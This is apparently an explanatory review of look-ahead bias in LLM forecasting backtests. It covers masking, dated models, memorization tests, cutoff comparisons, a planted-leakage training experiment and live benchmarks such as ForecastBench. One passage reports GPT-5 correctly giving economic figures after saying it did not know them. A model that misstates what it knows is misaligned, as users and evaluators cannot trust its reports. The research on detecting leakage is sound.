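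According to Mullins, the remaining difference in predictive power is an upper bound on look-ahead bias, since some of it comes from information lost in the rewriting. This assumes that removing names never improves predictions. But Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, found that trading results improved when they removed company names from headlines within the model's training period. They concluded that general knowledge of a company can distract the model from the content of a headline. If removing names both eliminates leakage and reduces distraction, the two effects partly cancel out, and the difference can understate the look-ahead bias.

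Models can often identify a company even when its name is masked. In Dehkordi and Parvini's test, commercial models identified 62% to 74% of masked companies, compared with a baseline of 28%. For example, an article about a new phone and its App Store is recognisably about Apple without the name. Rewriting the text more thoroughly makes the company harder to recognise but also removes evidence. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) reports that, when models judged the tone of companies' earnings calls, this loss was more pervasive and severe than look-ahead bias. It was particularly severe when the anonymisation removed numbers and objects.

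The approach is even harder to apply to questions on forecasting platforms. "Will Russia and Ukraine have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024?" is almost impossible to answer without the countries and the date, and a description detailed enough to support a good forecast would probably reveal them.

Other researchers correct the model while it generates its answer, without changing the text. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias in LLMs*, Merchant and Levy adjust a large model's word probabilities using two small models, one trained on information to forget and the other on information to keep. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes a method that subtracts the model's apparent memory of outcomes, by an amount set separately for each company. The method can also subtract legitimate beliefs if it misclassifies them as memories.

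### Training a model only on older text

Dated models avoid these problems because their training text stops at a cutoff date. Yan and colleagues trained 12 such models, called DatedGPT, one for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion weights and was trained on about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text collected by its cutoff.

They also had to keep later knowledge out of the second stage of training. They used a modern language model to turn documents from each year into question-answer pairs, but allowed it to use only words from the document and a fixed list of connecting words. A script rejected any pair that broke this rule.

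#### When later data helps

Yan and colleagues used the series to measure the effect of exposure to later data. They collected 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 and had the models classify each as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean version, the previous year's model classified each headline, so the 2016 model classified those from 2017. In the exposed version, the 2024 model classified all of them.

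A one-standard-deviation improvement in the clean model's judgement was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. For the exposed (2024) model, the figure was 0.330 points, about 17% larger. The difference between the two models' judgements also predicted returns, as one would expect if the exposed model had memorized some of the outcomes.

It may also have been better at reading headlines, since it did slightly better than the earliest models on general language tests. Yan and colleagues doubt that better data explains the result, partly because the clean results of another dated series, PIT, were stable for models from after 2014. A third series, ChronoGPT, did not show the same pattern of gains from exposure, though both versions predicted returns poorly.

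#### When later data hurts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, got the opposite result with models that forecast numbers instead of reading text. They used five sets of models, each with a separate version for every year, and gave every version the same history of market returns. For 2010 returns, for example, they compared the errors of the clean version, trained on data up to the end of 2009, with the average errors of the versions trained up to the end of 2010, 2011 and 2012.

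For the American market, the later versions had larger errors in 18 of 20 comparisons, which covered five sets of models at four forecast horizons. Adding the last year of data before the forecast slightly reduced the error, while adding the next year increased it much more, so the larger errors weren't because newer versions were generally worse. A simulated investor using the later versions also did worse, with a median loss of 1.77 percentage points a year after adjusting for risk.

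To see how data from the future can make a forecast worse, let *e* be the clean version's error (the outcome minus its forecast) and *d* the amount by which the later version changes the forecast. The new squared error is

(*e* − *d*)² = *e*² − 2*ed* + *d*².

The later version is more accurate only if 2*ed* is larger than *d*² on average. The changes must move the forecast toward the actual return often enough to make up for their size. Suppose that the clean version forecasts a return of 1% in each of two months, the later version forecasts 2%, and the actual returns are 3% and 0%. The squared error falls from 4 to 1 in the first month and rises from 1 to 4 in the second, so the average squared error is 2.5 for both versions.

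#### How both results can hold

The two results are compatible because the models probably use later data differently. A headline names a company and describes an event, so a language model that has read about what happened next can connect the headline to the outcome. A numerical model receives only a series of returns, which doesn't identify the company or the year. Training it on later years mostly changes the general patterns it learns, and patterns from 2012 markets may not apply to 2010.

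Numerical models can also benefit from later data. Chen and colleagues used versions trained on companies from around the world, and the later versions were slightly more accurate for the American market in the median comparison. A researcher therefore cannot infer the direction of the bias from the type of model.

Chen and colleagues stress that a forecast made with later data breaks the date rule even if that data makes the forecast worse. Nobody in January 2010 could have used a model trained on returns up to 2012, so its results do not show what an investor could have earned at the time. If the later data made the forecasts worse, the backtest understates how well the method would have worked.

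Even their clean versions contain some later knowledge, because researchers designed this type of model long after 2010. Restricting the training data does not remove what those researchers had learned by then about which designs work.

#### What a small dated model can show

The main drawback of dated models is that they are small. Training one DatedGPT model took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 chips, which a university can afford. Training a frontier model once for every as-of date would be prohibitively expensive.

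Small models can still be useful for narrow tasks. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) took a model first trained on text from 1976 to 1995 and trained it further on earnings calls up to 2023. The model then forecast whether executives would say particular words on calls in 2025 and 2026, and it did as well as comparable models first trained on modern text. In backtests on years covered by the models' training data, look-ahead bias inflated the results of one modern model 5.5 times as much as those of the model first trained on older text.

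General forecasting requires much more knowledge. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, the DatedGPT models for which Yan and colleagues give detailed results scored 23% to 24%, no better than guessing. In FinDendro, all the dated models that Qian and colleagues tested were close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. Backtests of these models are therefore weak evidence of how well a frontier model could forecast. They also cannot show how much leakage would inflate a frontier model's score, since a model that remembers far more outcomes may gain far more from them.

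## Measuring how far leakage has inflated a score

Nobody can make a leak-free copy of a released frontier model for comparison, so researchers have looked for signs that a model has memorized outcomes. More recently, they have also looked for ways to estimate how much that memorization improves its score.

### Tests that only detect leakage

One approach is to ask a model for predictions that nobody could have made at the time. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) gave Meta's Llama 2 70B extracts from 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020, using only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although it did not exist when the calls took place.

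They also gave the model biographies of the top two candidates in elections to the US House of Representatives and asked who would win. Even in races decided by two percentage points or less, it picked the winner 70–80% of the time. Economists usually treat such close results as unpredictable, so a forecaster without hindsight should be right about half the time.

A positive result in these tests is strong evidence of leakage, but a negative result means little because a model can remember many outcomes without mentioning the pandemic. The tests also don't show how much the leakage would improve a backtest score.

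Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, test what a model remembers about each case. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day, allowing "unknown" as an answer. They measure recall as the total probability the model gives to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, when the shares soared on news of a government loan, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%. Recall was at least 95% for about 23% of the cases from 2012 to 2023. In 2024, after the training cutoff, it was practically zero in all 7,806 cases.

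They then had the model judge headlines as good, neutral or bad for the share price. From 2012 to 2023, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher for each step up in the model's judgement. When recall was one standard deviation higher, this difference grew by 0.067 percentage points, which suggests that the model used remembered outcomes to judge the headlines. Another possible explanation is that headlines matter more on days with heavy news coverage, which a model remembers best.

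The pattern disappeared in 2024, as Gao and colleagues expected, but this is weak confirmation because recall was so close to zero that year that there was hardly any variation to compare. The direction the model remembered also predicted returns without any headline, and only where recall was high, which is stronger evidence.

Gao and colleagues say their test shows whether memories affect the forecasts, but not by how much. It could also miss memories that a model denies having, such as the economic figures GPT-5 picked correctly after saying it did not know them.

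### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Researchers often look for inflation by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Sarkar and Vafa warned that one period may be easier to predict than the other. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that the comparison can appear to show leakage even when leakage is impossible.

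They tested GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3 on resolved questions from *ForecastBench* (2024), a live test that compares AI systems with human forecasters. For each model, they used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its stated cutoff, so it could not have memorised the answers. They split these questions at the median resolution date and compared the earlier half with the later half. To allow for differences in difficulty, they measured the difference between the model's Brier score and that of a human crowd or prediction market on the same question.

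Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, because those questions were closer to the cutoff. Someone using the standard check would have wrongly attributed all four differences to leakage. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that period, the differences fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

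More questions would not solve the problem. Let *g* be the time from the cutoff to the date a question resolves, which is negative for questions that resolved before the cutoff. The average Brier score that a researcher observes is

*m*(*g*) = *m*₀(*g*) − *L*(*g*).

Here *m*₀ is the score the model would get without leakage, and *L* is the inflation. *m*₀ depends on both skill and recency. After the cutoff, *L* is zero, so the researcher observes *m*₀ directly. Before the cutoff, the researcher observes only *m*₀ − *L*, and many combinations of the two give the same difference.

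Suppose a model scores 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it, where lower is better. Without leakage, it might have scored 0.20 on the earlier questions too, which would mean an inflation of 0.05. It might also have scored 0.15 on them without leakage because of recency, which would mean no inflation. Or the earlier questions may have been harder, so that it would have scored 0.24 on them without leakage, which would mean an inflation of 0.09. A larger test would measure the 0.15 more precisely but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

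Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are consistent with any inflation from 0 to 1 − *m*, or 0.85 in this example. The upper end is unrealistic, since a model could score 0.25 by always saying 50%. But even if the honest score was no worse than 0.25, the inflation could be anywhere from 0 to 0.10. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff do not show that a backtest is free of leakage.

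### How much a partial memory is worth

A model can benefit from leakage without remembering an outcome clearly. Let *h* be its honest forecast, *Y* the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* the share of the way that memory pulls the forecast from *h* to *Y*. The forecast becomes

*p* = *h* + *w*(*Y* − *h*),

so its remaining error is *p* − *Y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *Y*). If *b*₀ = (*h* − *Y*)² is the honest Brier score, the new score is (1 − *w*)²*b*₀. The inflation is the difference:

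*b*₀ − (1 − *w*)²*b*₀ = *b*₀*w*(2 − *w*).

For example, if a model without leakage gives a 30% chance to an event that happened, its Brier score is 0.49. If memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 100%, the forecast becomes 65% and the score falls to 0.1225. This improvement of 0.3675 is 75% of what the model would gain from remembering the outcome perfectly. Even moving the forecast 30% of the way produces 51% of the full gain.

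The honest forecast matters just as much. If it already gave 90% to the outcome that occurred, the honest score is 0.01, and even a perfect memory can improve it by only 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates the score most on questions whose outcomes were surprising and well covered in the training data, and the share of questions that leaked is a poor guide to how much the score is inflated. The formula assumes that memory always moves the forecast towards the truth, but a faulty memory could move it the other way.

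### Two ways to estimate inflation

To separate the effect of leakage from the effect of recency, a researcher needs independent evidence of what the score would have been without leakage. A known training cutoff can provide it. If the score without leakage would change smoothly around the cutoff, any sudden worsening in the measured score there is due to leakage.

This jump measures leakage only for questions close to the cutoff. It can understate that leakage because the training data may not yet include news from the last few weeks before the cutoff, and because some questions are practically settled before the cutoff but resolve after it. To correct a whole backtest, the researcher also has to estimate what the score on older questions would have been without leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with programming problems, the correction for one version of GPT-4o ranged from −0.105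 to +0.172, depending on the curve they fitted.

A comparison with a clean model, one trained before any of the outcomes, can cover the whole backtest. Suppose again that the suspect model's score worsens from 0.15 to 0.20, while a clean model's score on the same questions worsens from 0.20 to 0.23. The clean model's change of 0.03 is presumably due to recency and harder questions. The other 0.02 of the suspect model's 0.05 change is inflation, so its corrected score before the cutoff is 0.17.

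The method assumes that without leakage both models' forecasts would have worsened by the same amount, even if one model is better overall. This is hard to guarantee because the clean model has an earlier cutoff, so its knowledge is already out of date when the other model's is still fresh. A weak clean model may also forecast about equally badly throughout, in which case the method counts the benefit of the stronger model's more recent knowledge as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model instead of the better-matched GPT-5, their estimate for Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

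### An experiment with planted leakage

To see how leakage affects forecasts when the truth is known, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of Qwen3.5 on 95 million tokens of text that were the same except for artificial news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports gave both copies similar background knowledge, but only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. They randomly assigned each question 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 reports.

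The copy that had seen the outcomes did no better on questions without reports (the difference was −0.003). Its advantage was about 0.01 with one report per question, 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. A single report therefore gave an advantage almost as large as the gap between the best two models in Liptay and colleagues' test. With 64 reports, the advantage rose from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted this general pattern but overestimated the inflation on the hardest questions, where the model learned less from the reports.

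Zhang and Stadie then looked for a jump at the planted cutoff, as an outsider would. The jump was 0.052 in the copy that had seen the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. The larger jump correctly identified the copy with leakage but overstated the inflation, which averaged 0.024. Part of the difference arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model lean towards "no" on every question. This did little harm to its forecasts before the cutoff but more afterwards, when "yes" was more common. A jump at a real model's cutoff could also include side effects like this.

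### What the estimates show for frontier models

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage in the forecasts of a frontier model, GPT-5.5. They compared it with GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1, earlier OpenAI models whose forecasts ForecastBench had recorded before the outcomes were known. Relative to those leak-free forecasts, GPT-5.5's score worsened by 0.078 (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its stated cutoff of December 2025. The largest jump at a date without a cutoff was 0.048.

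Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and 339 fell after it. A second comparison, with models from other companies, gave a jump of 0.034 that was not significant. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorized the same outcomes, which would hide some of the leakage. GPT-5.5 probably benefited from leakage, but given the planted experiment, it would be unwise to subtract 0.078 from its results.

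For five other models (Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M3), Zhang and Stadie used GPT-5 as the clean model and split the questions at July 2025. None showed significant inflation. Two estimates were significantly negative, which suggests that GPT-5 was not a perfect match and that the comparison may have hidden some leakage. For Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M3, whose stated cutoffs are in 2026, any leakage that was equal before and after July 2025 would also have cancelled out.

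The tests were also not very sensitive. They had an 80% chance of detecting inflation only if it reached 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. Inflation of 0.03 could easily have gone unnoticed, although it would be more than enough to reorder the leading models. The method works when leakage is large. On dated programming problems, where contamination was already well documented, it found jumps in the share of problems solved of 9 percentage points at GPT-4o's cutoff and 9.5 at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

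### Live tests as an outside check

A live test avoids these difficulties. Early claims about whether AI can match the best human forecasters relied on backtests, but more recent ones rely on live tests.

Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, presented a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. In a backtest on 177 Metaculus questions, the bot was 87.7% accurate, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called it superhuman because crowds usually forecast better than individuals. To prevent leakage, they relied on GPT-4o's stated cutoff of October 2023 and a date limit on the bot's news search.

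Critics questioned both safeguards in *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One of them searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran", restricting results to before October 2023. The top result was a 2022 article that included updates from April 2024, the period one of the test questions was about. The same critic later found that the bot's code did check when pages were last updated, but doubted the check was reliable. Others pointed out that search engines may rank articles higher if their predictions came true.

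Danny Halawi, whose 2024 dataset contained the question about Sudan, objected that GPT-4o could name the person who became Speaker of the House in late October 2023, which was the answer to one of the test questions. When Halawi ran the bot on 324 questions that opened after November 2023, it scored 0.195, compared with 0.141 for the crowd. Another participant found this result so poor that they wanted someone else to check the rerun.

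All these objections concern look-ahead bias, but the rerun does not show how much of the original result was due to it, because the rerun used different questions and was also a backtest with the same search method. If leakage through search helped the bot there too, its true performance was even worse. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024) criticised this and three similar papers for presenting their results misleadingly, and disclosed the company's commercial interest in the question. Metaculus offered to cover the costs if Phan and colleagues entered the bot in its live tournament.

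By July 2026, there was live evidence for a similar claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Cassi AI's system did best, and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute noted that many of the confidence intervals overlapped, so the results were better evidence of parity than of an AI lead.

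Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed the comparison. Good Judgment also has a commercial interest, because it sells superforecasters' predictions. It objected that the human forecasts dated from July 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters usually do better when they work in teams and update their forecasts. The institute had to use a statistical adjustment to compare these human forecasts with AI forecasts on later questions, and it acknowledged that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. This is a serious problem for the claim of parity, but it is not look-ahead bias, because neither the people nor the AI systems had information from the future.

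Good Judgment also pointed out that ForecastBench supplies market prices with some questions, and that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Using these prices isn't look-ahead bias either, since they were public when the model made its forecasts. But the high correlation raises the question of whether AI systems add anything to the market's forecast.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using ForecastBench results up to 11 August 2026. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day their forecasts were due. After correcting for the number of comparisons, none did significantly better. This standard is slightly harsh, because the supplied prices were ten days older and copying them would have worsened a forecaster's Brier score by about 0.008. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to a significant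 improvement on the market price, scoring 0.022 and 0.017 better. The superforecasters had also seen market prices, so the supplied prices did not give the AI systems an unfair advantage over them.

Good Judgment also cited a *Financial Times* backtest on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system forecast about as well as the market. Leakage would have helped the AI, so leakage cannot explain why it failed to beat the market.

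Metaculus has a more recent human baseline in its *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), which covers 173 bots that forecast events from January to May 2026. A team of ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions and beat the leading bots. The report of parity used different questions and individual human forecasts, so the two results do not directly conflict. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026. Good Judgment warned that repeating the same design would provide newer human forecasts but would not show what superforecasters can do when they work together and update their views.
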